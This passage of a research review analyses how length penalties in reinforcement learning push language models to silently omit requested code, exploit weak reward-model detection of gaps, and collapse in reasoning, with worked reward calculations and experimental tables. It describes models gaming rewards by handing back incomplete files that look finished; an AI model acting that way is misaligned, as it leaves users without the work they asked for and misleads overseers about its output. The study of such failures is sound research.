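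But the request was for the full file. Saving a shortened file over the original deletes the missing methods, as would saving one with placeholder comments. Applying a set of edits leaves those methods in place. Python will usually load the shortened file without an error. In this respect the omission is worse than GPT-4 Turbo's "existing methods unchanged" comments, from which the reader could at least tell that something was missing. The benchmark checks the size of the remaining class and rightly fails these answers.

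The remaining code may not work either, because an earlier method or another file in the project may call one of the missing methods. The researchers checked whether the later methods called the extracted function, which establishes that those methods needed no edits, but not that the rest of the program can run without them. In the "diffsettings" task, the method to be moved is `output_hash`, according to a task list from CEDARScript, a code-editing tool that works with Aider. The file appears to be part of the web framework Django. Debian's *diffsettings.py* contains a command that lists how a site's settings differ from the defaults, and "hash" is one of its output modes. If the code for another mode came after `output_hash`, truncating the file would break that mode, even though the user had asked for a change that should have had no visible effect.

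The model therefore did the part of the task that required thought but skipped the routine typing. This is milder than what GPT-4 Turbo's users described, since GPT-4 Turbo sometimes replaced the body of the method it had to move. Feron and the co-author also observed a different symptom, early stopping, and did not report placeholder comments. Their experiment supports the claim that length pressure can lead to missing code, but it does not reproduce the behaviour GPT-4 Turbo became known for.

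### How well the experiment isolates the penalty

The control model was trained without a length penalty. It had the same mathematics problems and the same number of steps as the first stage of the compressed model's training, but it did not drop the later methods in the same way. Ordinary training on mathematics is therefore unlikely to explain the omissions.

The second stage weakens the comparison. *RL Length Penalty Checkpoints* records that the run at α = 0.6 started from the finished α = 0.4 model and had its KL term switched off. So besides the length penalty, the compressed model had 60 more training steps than the control, with no KL term to keep it near the original model during those steps. A clean control would have had the same 60 extra steps at α = 0, also without the KL term.

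The model card also notes that this run collapsed from step 90 onwards, although the researchers reported no collapse in their training. The refactoring test used the model from step 60, before the collapse. Its good performance on the rearranged files suggests that it still worked properly, but a developer would be unlikely to release a model from a run that was about to collapse. The test does not show whether the same omissions occur at penalties mild enough for training to remain stable.

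Feron and the co-author examined only two of the benchmark's 89 tasks in detail, "diffsettings" and "config", and chose them because accuracy had dropped so much there. They describe this part of their work as qualitative. Studying some of the worst-affected tasks is a sensible way to find out how a failure happens, but a poor way to estimate how common it is. A separate test used a judge model to assess how a model trained at α = 0.4 answered 100 ordinary chat prompts. It found no clear increase in answers that told the user too little.

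### From mathematics to other work

Training on mathematics can affect how a model copies Python. In a mathematics problem, only the number at the very end earns the reward, so a model can learn to drop any earlier text that the number does not depend on. Arora and Zanette recommend their method "whenever the chain of thought is not required in the final answer". In a refactoring task, the long text is the final answer, so the same habit can delete code the user asked for.

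*Correct concise and complete multistage training for adaptive reasoning* describes a training recipe that removes the summary between the reasoning and the final answer from some of its training data before applying an adaptive length penalty with a verifiable reward. The summary is redundant when the goal is a short answer to a mathematics problem, but someone who had asked for an explanation would want to keep it.

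In a larger study, *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters and confirmed that the learned tendency to write less generalised across domains and levels of difficulty. *Leash* (2025) describes a penalty whose weight rises when answers exceed a target length and falls when they are under it. On a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a version of Qwen3-4B, this penalty shortened reasoning by an average of 60 per cent across tasks that included some outside mathematics, while maintaining performance.

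These results make it less surprising that Feron and the co-author saw effects on spelling and code. But Wu's results and those in *Leash* concern reasoning length and the quality of results. If a benchmark checks only the final answer, its score can stay level while the model delivers less of what was requested. The claim that omissions transfer, not just brevity, still depends on the tests by Feron and the co-author.

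### Penalties without a quality gate

The reward in those experiments could never be higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one, but with a fixed penalty per token it can be. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested such a penalty by training Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, on school mathematics with GRPO. Each correct answer received 1 point, and every answer, right or wrong, lost 0.005 points per token.

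| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 50 steps | Mean length before and after, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% | 35.6% | 78.4 → 29.4 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% | 8.1% | 97.3 → 39.5 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% | 83.9% | 41.3 → 17.7 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% | 54.3% | 40.1 → 16.6 |

On GSM8K, training made the model much less accurate but raised its reward by two fifths, because the reduction in the length penalty outweighed the loss in accuracy. Before training, an average answer earned 0.539 for accuracy and lost 0.392 for length, for a net reward of 0.147. After training, it earned 0.356 and lost 0.147, for a net reward of 0.209. The original solutions were only about 80 tokens long and contained little padding, so training soon removed steps that the model needed.

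A run from the brikdavies account, described in *DeepScaleR GDPO Length Penalty*, had the opposite outcome. It trained Qwen3-4B on 1,840 problems chosen because models solved them 99 to 100 per cent of the time. This penalty had no quality gate either. The mean response length fell from 1,414 tokens to 61 after 100 steps and was 92 near the end. According to the model card, the model still solved these easy problems.

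The penalty was tiny. A response of 1,414 tokens lost less than 0.05 points, while a correct answer earned 1 point. The penalty probably had such a large effect because nearly all the answers in each group were correct, and group-relative training cancels the penalty weight in that case. The model could shorten its responses by more than 90 per cent and stay accurate because the problems were easy enough to solve without most of its reasoning. The run tested only mathematics, so it does not show whether a model trained to be this brief would still copy out a whole class in a coding task.

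### Larger models and preference training

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the refactoring result on Qwen3-4B or any other model. A replication would take little work because the trained models are public. They include a version of Qwen3-8B trained at α = 0.4, for which Feron and the co-author reported no refactoring results. A larger model might omit less because it can keep track of the user's requests more reliably, or it might omit more because it is better at recognising which parts of a task it can skip. The existing experiments do not favour either guess. Wu's work extends to 30 billion parameters, but it shows only that larger models also learn to be brief.

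The evidence gap is wider for RLHF, where researchers have tried length penalties in preference training several times but did not measure omissions. Singhal and colleagues compared rewards, lengths and win rates. *ODIN Disentangled Reward Mitigates Hacking in RLHF* improved on this by running a large grid of training configurations, some with the penalty of Singhal and colleagues, and plotting the best evaluation score that each approach reached at each length. Comparing scores at the same length prevents a method from looking good merely because the judge likes long answers. But a single score for overall quality cannot show whether a lower-scoring answer is badly written or incomplete.

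*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) comes closer to everyday chat use by applying reinforcement learning to general-domain tasks. It tracked the lengths of the reasoning and the final answer separately. Without a length penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length, which the paper treats as reward hacking in favour of longer responses. With the penalty, both grew moderately, and the answers were shorter than without it. A length penalty can therefore still leave room for the final answer to grow, and here it seems to have led the model to reason more instead of padding its answers. But the comparison uses character counts, so it does not show whether the shorter answers still covered everything in the prompt.

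Omissions could be more or less common in RLHF than in Feron and the co-author's experiment. Their reward depended only on the final number, so training never penalised the model for leaving out text that a reader would have wanted. A reward model scores the full answer and can give a lower score for a missing method, which should discourage such omissions. But it may fail to detect the gap, particularly in a long file where everything present is correct. The incomplete answer would then pass a quality gate based on that score and be rewarded for being short.

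## Why does the model leave work out instead of writing more tightly?

A model under a length penalty can shorten its answer by leaving out work or by writing more tightly. Leaving out work often lowers the quality score very little, and it is easier to learn through training than tighter writing that keeps everything the user asked for. The trade-off between score and length is the same for RLHF and for verifiable rewards. The evidence comes from both kinds of training, and some of it from tests of finished models.

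### What the shortcut is worth

Suppose a user asks for a complete source file. The reward model scores a complete 1,200-token version at 0.80. A 300-token version replaces most of the code with placeholder comments, but the remaining code is correct and tidy, so it scores 0.72. The penalty weight is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens.

| Answer | Tokens | Score | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,200 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
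| With placeholders | 300 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Complete but tighter | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The placeholder version beats the ordinary complete file by 0.01. As with the five-function program earlier, an omission pays when

λ > (score of complete answer − score of incomplete answer) / (tokens saved)

The right-hand side is the quality lost per token saved. Here it is 0.08/900, or about 0.089 per 1,000 tokens, just below the weight of 0.1.

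The tighter file would have earned more than either. At this weight, any complete version shorter than 1,100 tokens earns more than the placeholder version, provided it still scores 0.80. A heavier penalty makes it harder for a concise, complete file to earn more than one that leaves work out. If the developer doubles the weight to get shorter answers, the placeholder version earns 0.66, and a complete file has to be shorter than 700 tokens to beat it, which means cutting more than 40 per cent of the text without losing any content.

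### Length is exact, completeness is estimated

An answer with three quarters of the file missing loses only a tenth of its score because completeness affects the reward only through the reward model's general assessment of the answer. The penalty, by contrast, uses an exact token count. Suppose the missing code deserves a deduction of 0.40 and the reward model makes that deduction on only one prompt in five. The average loss is then 0.08, as in the example. If a reward model detects a share d of omissions and deducts q for each one it detects, omission raises the average reward when the penalty weight λ exceeds d · q divided by the tokens saved. Halving the detection rate halves this threshold.

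Tests of language models as reviewers suggest that d can be low. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed a fact from some clinical notes and added or altered one in others. Eight versions of a language-model judge then scored each flawed note and its original separately. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94 per cent of the time when content was added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when it was omitted; chance would give 50. A reward model does much the same task when it scores a complete and an incomplete answer to one prompt. But these were prompted judges reading medical notes, and they could not reason before answering.

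The same asymmetry appears in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), where three Qwen2.5 models reviewed answer keys with planted mistakes. The models caught 71 to 86 per cent of the added wrong entries, but the two smaller ones restored only 10 and 15 per cent of the missing correct entries. The largest restored 37.5 per cent, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for every key that was already correct.

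In its code task, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a set of proposed code changes from GitHub and a copy missing about a tenth of the changed lines, then asked them to list the missing lines. The best model scored 40 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. When the task was to find inserted foreign lines instead, all three models tested scored above 86 per cent. These models date from early 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a reward model usually has a harder task because it has no complete original to compare against.

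Fu and colleagues suggest that attention in these models works by looking up text that is present, so a gap gives it nothing to find. In support, marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by an average of 35.7 per cent. If reward models also detect placeholders more easily than silent gaps, RLHF should gradually favour answers that omit code without marking the gap. The model from Feron and a co-author omitted methods silently, but its training involved no reward model, so it does not test this idea.

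Human raters may not have the same asymmetry. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. People who miss most omissions will still produce comparisons in which the incomplete answer wins.

Verifiable rewards can be better at catching omissions, since a program usually fails a test that calls a missing function. But if no test calls the function, leaving it out doesn't lower the test score, and any positive weight on the length penalty makes the total reward higher without it.

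### Why code is especially exposed

When a user wants a small change to a large file, most of a complete answer is copied text. If an empty answer scores zero, the 300 tokens of the placeholder version add 2.4 points per 1,000 tokens. The other 900 tokens of the complete file add 0.089 per 1,000, which is 27 times less. A rater who wants to know whether the change works has little reason to read the copied part, but the length penalty still applies to it in full. Feron and a co-author's most compressed model dropped this kind of text.

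Less of a program than of a prose answer can be cut without harm, too. A chat answer can lose its greeting, its restatement of the question and its closing summary, but a program needs every branch and declaration in some form. A shorter program with the same behaviour often exists, but finding it can mean redesigning the code, and the result may be harder to read. This is an inference from how code works, and nobody appears to have measured how much of a typical generated file a model could safely remove.

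Reward models are also weaker on realistic code. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) profiled more than 50 of them in *Themis* and found limited proficiency in anything beyond functional correctness. Earlier benchmarks mostly paired a working and a buggy Python solution to a short competition problem, so a reward model can do well on them without judging a long file with its last third missing.

Automatic tests are hard to use here. Paul and colleagues point out that tests need self-contained, runnable code, while most real code depends on other files or libraries. A developer training a model on edits to real projects may therefore have to rely on a reward model to score the long answers whose completeness is hardest to judge.

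### One weight for prompts of every length

A developer normally sets one penalty weight for the whole training run. At 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a useless 100-token preamble in a chat answer lowers the reward by only 0.01. A program that needs 6,000 tokens loses 0.60, which is three quarters of the 0.80 reward for a good file in the example.

Li and colleagues tested a related rule, a single length threshold for all problems, in training with verifiable rewards. With a threshold of 4,000 tokens, accuracy on the MATH500 set, where answers are naturally short, was 86.5 per cent, compared with 87.2 per cent for ordinary GRPO. The drop was much larger on AIME 2024, whose problems are much harder and need longer reasoning. Accuracy there was 32.5 per cent, compared with 41.0 per cent for ordinary GRPO.

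The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a shopper will search for next, trained with a reward that combines automatic checks and a language-model judge. When a separate length budget for each input replaced a single fixed one, the median reasoning fell from 42 tokens to 24 and quality rose from 74.0 to 75.2 per cent, so evidently the reasoning could be cut more for some inputs than for others.

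### How a gap of 0.01 becomes a full-strength signal

A lead of 0.01 looks too small to matter. In group-relative training, it can matter as much as any other difference. Take a group that contains only the complete file (0.68) and the placeholder version (0.69). The mean is 0.685, and each reward lies 0.005 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.005. The advantages are

(0.69 − 0.685)/0.005 = +1 and (0.68 − 0.685)/0.005 = −1

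Training encourages the placeholders and discourages the complete file just as strongly as if the reward gap had been 0.5. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) gives the advantage for two answers as (r₁ − r₂)/(2σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Since σ is half the reward gap, the higher-scoring answer's advantage is 1 for any nonzero gap. The paper is therefore wrong to conclude that the advantage grows without limit as the two lengths converge.

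Training reinforces a rare shortcut even more strongly in larger groups. If seven of eight answers are complete and one has placeholders, the placeholder answer's advantage is +2.65 and each complete answer's is −0.38. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, describes the same inflated advantage for any group that splits seven to one.

The amplification depends on every answer in the group scoring well. Suppose a group has two complete files at 0.68, one placeholder version at 0.69 and one broken program at 0.20. The broken program raises the standard deviation to 0.21, so the advantages of the other three answers become 0.56, 0.56 and 0.61, and the placeholder version has almost no lead. Amplification therefore gets worse as the model improves and fewer of its answers fail outright.

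Normalisation can favour omission even when omission lowers the average reward. Suppose the reward model detects the missing code on one prompt in five and deducts 0.60 when it does. The average loss is 0.12, more than the 0.09 that the shorter answer saves in penalty, so the earlier condition favours the complete file. But when each group contains one complete file and one placeholder version, the placeholder version gets an advantage of +1 on four prompts and −1 on the fifth, however large the deduction, for an average of +0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the reward difference within each pair, so a severe but rare deduction counts no more than a small saving in penalty.

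The way GRPO averages its updates adds to this. The standard version divides each answer's advantage evenly among its tokens, so an advantage of +1 on a 300-token answer pushes each token four times as hard as an advantage of −1 on a 1,200-token answer.

Training can discourage a complete answer even under a quality gate. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six answers under a verifiable reward, three correct and three wrong. After a length penalty, the correct answers have rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, while the wrong ones have zero. The longest correct answer still has a higher reward than every wrong one, but its reward is below the group's average. Its advantage therefore drops from +1 to −0.17, and training makes it less likely.

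Experimental evidence also suggests that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies unimportant differences in RLHF. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model, with and without the division. Removing it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent, but made little difference in mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. The paper attributes this to noise in reward-model scores, which the division enlarges when the real differences within a group are small.

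That experiment had no length penalty, but adding one should make the problem worse, because it favours shorter answers on every prompt. Random errors in the scores favour different answers on different prompts, so they largely cancel out over a long run.

Some versions of group-relative training, such as Dr. GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the effect for pass-or-fail rewards. With the division, an improvement on a prompt that the model solves with probability p has a weight of 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at 50 per cent and about 10 at 99 per cent. Without it, the weight is 1 for every p.

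In the file example, the advantages shrink to +0.005 and −0.005 without division by the standard deviation. Prompts with larger reward differences then dominate the training, but the placeholder version still has the positive advantage. Dividing amplifies small differences and so makes omission more likely, but omission can occur without it. Feron and the co-author did not divide by the standard deviation, and their model still left out methods.

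### Why omission comes before concision

Training can reinforce only what the policy already writes from time to time, and for long code that includes omissions. *LLMigrate* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate parts of the Linux kernel from C to Rust. GPT-4o skipped a substantial block or replaced it with a comment in 1.67 per cent of translations below 200 lines and 47.4 per cent at around 700 lines. OpenAI may have penalised length when training GPT-4o, but the base model in the LIFEBench study, which had no such training, also refused long tasks. A length penalty therefore probably only has to make an existing shortcut more frequent.

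Leaving out a method takes one unusual choice, to write a placeholder comment where the method should begin, and saves hundreds of tokens, whereas tightening a file thoroughly takes many separate choices that each save a few. If the policy writes placeholders in one answer out of 20, about a third of groups of eight answers contain at least one. If a tight version depends on ten independent choices, each with a probability of one half, it appears in about one answer in 1,000, and fewer than 1 per cent of groups contain one.

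Partly tightened answers are far more common, and they earn more reward. But saving 20 tokens adds only 0.002 to the reward in the example, and the reward model's scores may easily vary by more than that between equally good answers. Learning which small choices helped would therefore take many samples. The choice between a placeholder and a method accounts for nearly all of the difference in length, so its effect is much easier to learn.

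The algorithm trains the policy only on its own samples, and Liu and colleagues show that a widely used model often omits code. The rest of this explanation is inference, and no published experiment appears to have followed a code model through training and recorded whether omissions or tighter code came first.

Results from the shopping model suggest that the important distinction is between cutting whole blocks and rewriting line by line. One of its training runs had a fixed penalty on reasoning and no quality gate. Early in the run, median reasoning length fell to 6 tokens while quality rose to 72.8 per cent, from 65.5 before this training. Much of the reasoning had been unnecessary, and the model could drop it in one piece. As training continued under the penalty, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and quality fell to 64.8 per cent.

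The judge scored the wording of the queries at 0.81 with the length penalty and 0.76 without it. It separately scored how well the queries fitted the shopper's actual behaviour, and that score was 0.39 with the penalty and 0.76 without it. A judge that mainly assessed wording would therefore have preferred the queries written under the penalty.

If this pattern holds for code, a model should first drop introductions and explanations, which can be cut harmlessly, then whole methods, and only later find shorter ways to write the methods it keeps. In a file with no introduction or explanation, it would start by dropping methods.

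### A general result about incomplete rewards

Lambert connects over-optimisation to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a precise version of the law for rewards that leave out something people value.

In their model, a state of the world has L attributes. A person's utility rises with each of them, but limited resources mean that not all can be high at once. (Formally, a state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and increases with every attribute.) Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. A machine optimises a proxy for the person's utility that includes only J of the attributes, with J less than L, and increases with each of those J.

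The first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the machine could increase the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one, so the state would not be final.

The person may not be worse off, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives the condition under which the losses are eventually larger. For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then, if an attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough, fully optimising any such proxy pushes utility below whatever level one chooses. Diminishing returns on each attribute, together with some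 technical conditions, guarantee compactness.

With a length penalty, the model is rewarded for brevity and for the visible quality of its code but mostly not for completeness, and leaving out a method frees tokens. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates problems of this kind to the economics of incentives, where an employer cannot fully observe what a worker does. Pay that depends only on the measurable part of a job tends to draw effort away from the rest.

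The theorems apply to training only in part. In the file example, the reward model gives completeness some weight, but too little, at 0.08 points for 900 tokens. The first theorem fits more closely when the reward cannot detect the omission, as with a function that no test calls. Both theorems also describe optimisation carried to its limit, whereas developers stop training after a certain number of steps and often restrain the policy with a KL term. Finally, the loss from one answer is bounded. An empty file is useless but not arbitrarily bad, so the second theorem's most dramatic conclusion does not apply.

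The theorems explain why continued pressure to be shorter should eventually make a model leave out unmeasured work, but they don't predict how many training steps that will take. A model that starts out verbose can become shorter at first without losing anything, as the shopping model did.

### Is a well-tuned weight enough?

For the prompt in the example, the complete file earns more than the placeholder version at any weight below 0.089 per 1,000 tokens. At 0.05, the complete file earns 0.74 and the placeholder version 0.705. The tighter complete file earns 0.75, so the penalty still encourages concision.

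Some experiments support tuning the length penalty. In the RLHF runs of *ODIN* (2024), an adjustable penalty per token improved on ordinary training with both algorithms tested. But it helped less than removing length from the reward model's score, and *ODIN* found no simple rule for choosing the training settings. Tuning is difficult partly because the relation between reward and length keeps shifting as the policy changes, so a penalty weight that suits the start of a run may not suit its end.

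Li and colleagues, who work with both RLHF and verifiable rewards, were less successful. Every weight they tried for an additive penalty reduced the task reward. However, they were arguing for their own method, and a smaller weight might have done better. The training algorithms may also explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues used GRPO, which, unlike the two algorithms in *ODIN*, divides by the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt.

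A single penalty weight has to satisfy the condition for every prompt. Suppose a model can cut 5,000 copied tokens from a long file for a loss of 0.05 in score. Omission then raises the total reward at any weight above 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. At that weight, the penalty for a 100-token preamble is only 0.001, which has little effect unless group normalisation amplifies it. If the reward model doesn't detect the omission, the score doesn't fall, so any positive weight favours omission. A reward model that prefers brevity, like several that Fein and colleagues tested, can favour omission even without a length penalty.

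A developer also needs a way to tell whether the penalty weight is well tuned. If the evaluation's judge overlooks missing content, a weight that causes omissions can look successful because answers get shorter while scores hold steady. Tuning can work when prompts need answers of similar length and the developer measures completeness directly. For a general assistant that handles both chat and long files, it is more promising to change the form of the penalty so that brevity cannot make up for missing work.

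## When does length pressure make training collapse?

Sustained length pressure can shorten a model's reasoning until it fails at problems it could solve before training. Researchers call this collapse. Most documented cases come from training on mathematics with verifiable rewards. In RLHF, some of Singhal and colleagues' penalised runs did not converge, but in those runs the reward only failed to rise.

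### Two brevity bonuses, five runs

In June 2026, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* defined collapse numerically. A run has collapsed when mean reasoning length falls below a task-specific threshold (500 tokens on the MATH-500 test) and accuracy stays at least 5 per cent below its peak for 200 or more consecutive steps. The accuracy condition distinguishes collapse from the shorter reasoning that the developer wanted.

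The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on about 15,000 mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers to each. Apart from a fixed reward for correct formatting, an answer earned

r = c + 0.3 · c · (1 − ℓ/L) − β · (1 − c) · (1 − ℓ/L)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is the limit of 8,192. A correct answer therefore receives a brevity bonus of up to 0.3, and β sets the size of the length term for wrong answers. Before training, the model scored 88.8 per cent on MATH-500 with 5,553 tokens per answer. The table gives accuracy and mean total tokens during training.

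| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

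Every run with a non-zero β collapsed. Even with β = 0.01, thirty times weaker than the bonus for correct answers, accuracy had fallen by more than 20 points by step 800. At step 400, the same run had looked successful, with answers about half their original length and accuracy down by only one point.

How long this harmless phase lasts depends on how much padding the model's solutions contain. The small Llama model in *Selective Latent Thinking* wrote short solutions to begin with and had no such phase. It had lost 12 points of accuracy on GSM8K by step 30.

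The second run at β = 0 also collapsed, before the run at β = 0.10 did. If each run had a 50% chance of collapsing, all three runs with non-zero β would collapse one time in eight, so these five runs alone are weak evidence against penalties on wrong answers. The paper's wider tally is more persuasive, with collapses in all eight cases that had a continuous length term on wrong answers and in one of the six that did not. But the first group appears to include the reward from *GRPO-LEAD* (2025), which gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length. Moving it to the second group changes the counts to seven of seven and two of seven.

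At β = 0.10, the printed formula deducts 0.1 from a wrong answer with no reasoning and nothing from one that reaches the limit. It therefore penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, while the paper's explanation assumes the opposite. If the researchers ran the formula as printed, the bonus for short correct answers is a more likely cause of those collapses than any pressure on wrong answers. One other configuration, which gave every answer, right or wrong, a reward of c − 0.3 · ℓ/L, does fit the explanation. It ended at 68.0 per cent accuracy and 561 tokens.

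### How a penalty on long failures produces quick ones

Take that last reward and a hard problem on which four attempts all fail, after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. Without a length term, all four earn zero and the group provides no training signal. With it, the rewards are about −0.07, −0.15, −0.22 and −0.29, and the advantages are

+1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34

Training now makes the 2,000-token failure more likely, although it may be no closer to a solution than the others. Training discourages the 8,000-token attempt most, even though that attempt may have been one correction away from the right answer. A penalty weight of 0.01 would give the same four advantages, because normalisation cancels out the weight.

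The next attempts at similar problems are shorter, so fewer succeed and more groups consist entirely of failures. With 16 answers per problem, a model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time gets all of them wrong on 2.8 per cent of problems, and one that succeeds 5 per cent of the time does so on 44 per cent. As accuracy falls, length determines more and more of what the model learns. Because one policy answers every problem, the model can also start giving up early on problems it used to solve.

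Length pressure is weaker in groups that mix right and wrong answers. At 70 per cent accuracy, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.46, and nearly all of it comes from the gap between right and wrong answers, so length shifts a wrong answer's advantage only slightly. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* argues that this slight pressure accumulates over many steps, while all-wrong groups add explosive updates. "Explosive" overstates the size of these updates, since no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed √15, or about 3.9.

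Penalising failures does not always end this way. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a length reward applied only to correct answers with one applied to all answers. Applying it to all answers gave lower accuracy and longer output. The paper attributes this to short wrong answers and long correct ones receiving similar rewards, which weakened the pressure to shorten correct answers.

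### Collapse when only correct answers are penalised

Dai, Liu and Si (2025) saw a collapse similar to the one at β = 0. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward of Arora and Zanette, which gives wrong answers zero and ranks correct ones by length. The penalty weight was 0.2, half the main setting used by Feron and a co-author. Partway through training, answers were 55 per cent of their original length, and average accuracy on five tests was 81.9 per cent, the same as before training. With longer training, answers shrank to 10 per cent of their original length and accuracy fell to 68.5 per cent. The decline began after about 40 steps.

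The collapse reduced accuracy far more on hard problems than on easy ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the collapsed model used 250 tokens instead of 2,370, and its accuracy fell by less than one point. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, its accuracy fell from 74.1 to 32.1 per cent. A developer who tested only on easy problems would have seen a large gain in efficiency and missed the loss of accuracy on hard ones.

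Training can collapse when every answer in a group is correct, because only length then separates the rewards. A model with a 95 per cent success rate produces such groups 44 per cent of the time. Dai and colleagues likewise observed that reasoning shrinks rapidly when the training data are too easy. All-correct groups cannot fully explain the collapse they saw, however, because they had chosen problems that the model solved in two to six of eight attempts. They suggest that the model cuts reasoning paths before it has learned which ones it needs.

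### A diluted baseline and a penalty that ignores difficulty

Two more faults come from the way group-relative training compares answers. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a reward of 1 − γℓ for a correct answer of ℓ tokens and zero for a wrong one. If n of G answers are correct, a correct answer's advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, is

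(1 − n/G) − γ · (ℓ − (n/G) · mean length of the correct answers)

The first part rewards correctness. The second part should compare the answer's length with the average length of the correct answers, but it multiplies that average by n/G, the share of answers that are correct. Peng and colleagues call this dilution of the length baseline. Suppose γ is 0.0001 and a group has two correct answers, of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and two wrong ones.

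| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Part due to length | Part due to length, against correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.8 | +0.45 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.6 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Wrong (each) | 0 | −0.35 | none | none |

The correct answers average 3,000 tokens, but the formula compares them with 1,500. It therefore penalizes the 2,000-token answer even though that answer is shorter than average.

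This fault probably does not cause collapse. The dilution takes the same 0.15 from both correct answers, so it weakens the reward for being right without strengthening the preference for the shorter one. When Peng and colleagues removed the correction for dilution from their method, answers on MATH-500 became longer (3,973 tokens instead of 3,248) and accuracy barely changed.

The other fault, which they call difficulty-penalty mismatch, comes from using one γ for every problem. If a hard problem has one correct answer of 12,000 tokens and three wrong ones, the correct answer earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the wrong ones earn zero. The group mean is −0.05, so training discourages the correct answer, which has an advantage of −0.15, and encourages the wrong ones, which have +0.05 each. On an easy problem with four correct answers of 500, 600, 700 and 800 tokens, the advantages range only from +0.015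 to −0.015, which Peng and colleagues consider too little to remove padding.

Their experiments support the point about hard problems. A version of their method with a static penalty scored 21.9 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 26.5 per cent when the penalty weakened on harder problems. The point about easy problems no longer holds when advantages are divided by the standard deviation, as in standard GRPO. The advantages of the four easy answers then range from +1.34 to −1.34. When Peng and colleagues trained DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with a plain linear penalty, accuracy fell most on easy problems. On GSM8K, answers shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224 and accuracy fell from 86.9 to 77.2 per cent. On AIME 2025, answers shrank by less than a quarter and accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

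In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) blame the training algorithm more than the penalty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a crude penalty that gave zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. At the start, all 16 answers to nearly half of the prompts earned zero. Under GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. When they normalised advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps. With further changes, including discarding prompts whose answers all had the same reward, the model regained its full accuracy with output more than 70 per cent shorter.

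So severe length pressure need not end in collapse. But a cut-off differs from a per-token penalty because it gives a 500-token answer no more reward than a 3,500-token one. Normalisation within groups cannot be the only cause of collapse, since the run at α = 0.6 by Feron and a co-author collapsed without dividing by the standard deviation.

### From a useful shortcut to no reasoning

The shopping model in the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* collapsed under a reward closer to RLHF's. The reward depended on whether the model's output matched the shopper's actual searches, whether the shopper's past behaviour supported it, and how a language-model judge assessed it. Early in its run with an ungated length penalty, while quality was still rising, the model went almost straight from the shopper's history to a search query, which the report calls direct prediction.

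Skipping reasoning does little harm on many inputs. In a separate test, giving the model a written rationale raised word overlap with the real query, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.023 when the shopper's behaviour pointed directly to one need and by 0.087 when it pointed to several. A policy that stops reasoning on the simple cases therefore saves tokens with almost no loss in quality, but the penalty then rewards it for skipping reasoning on the ambiguous cases too.

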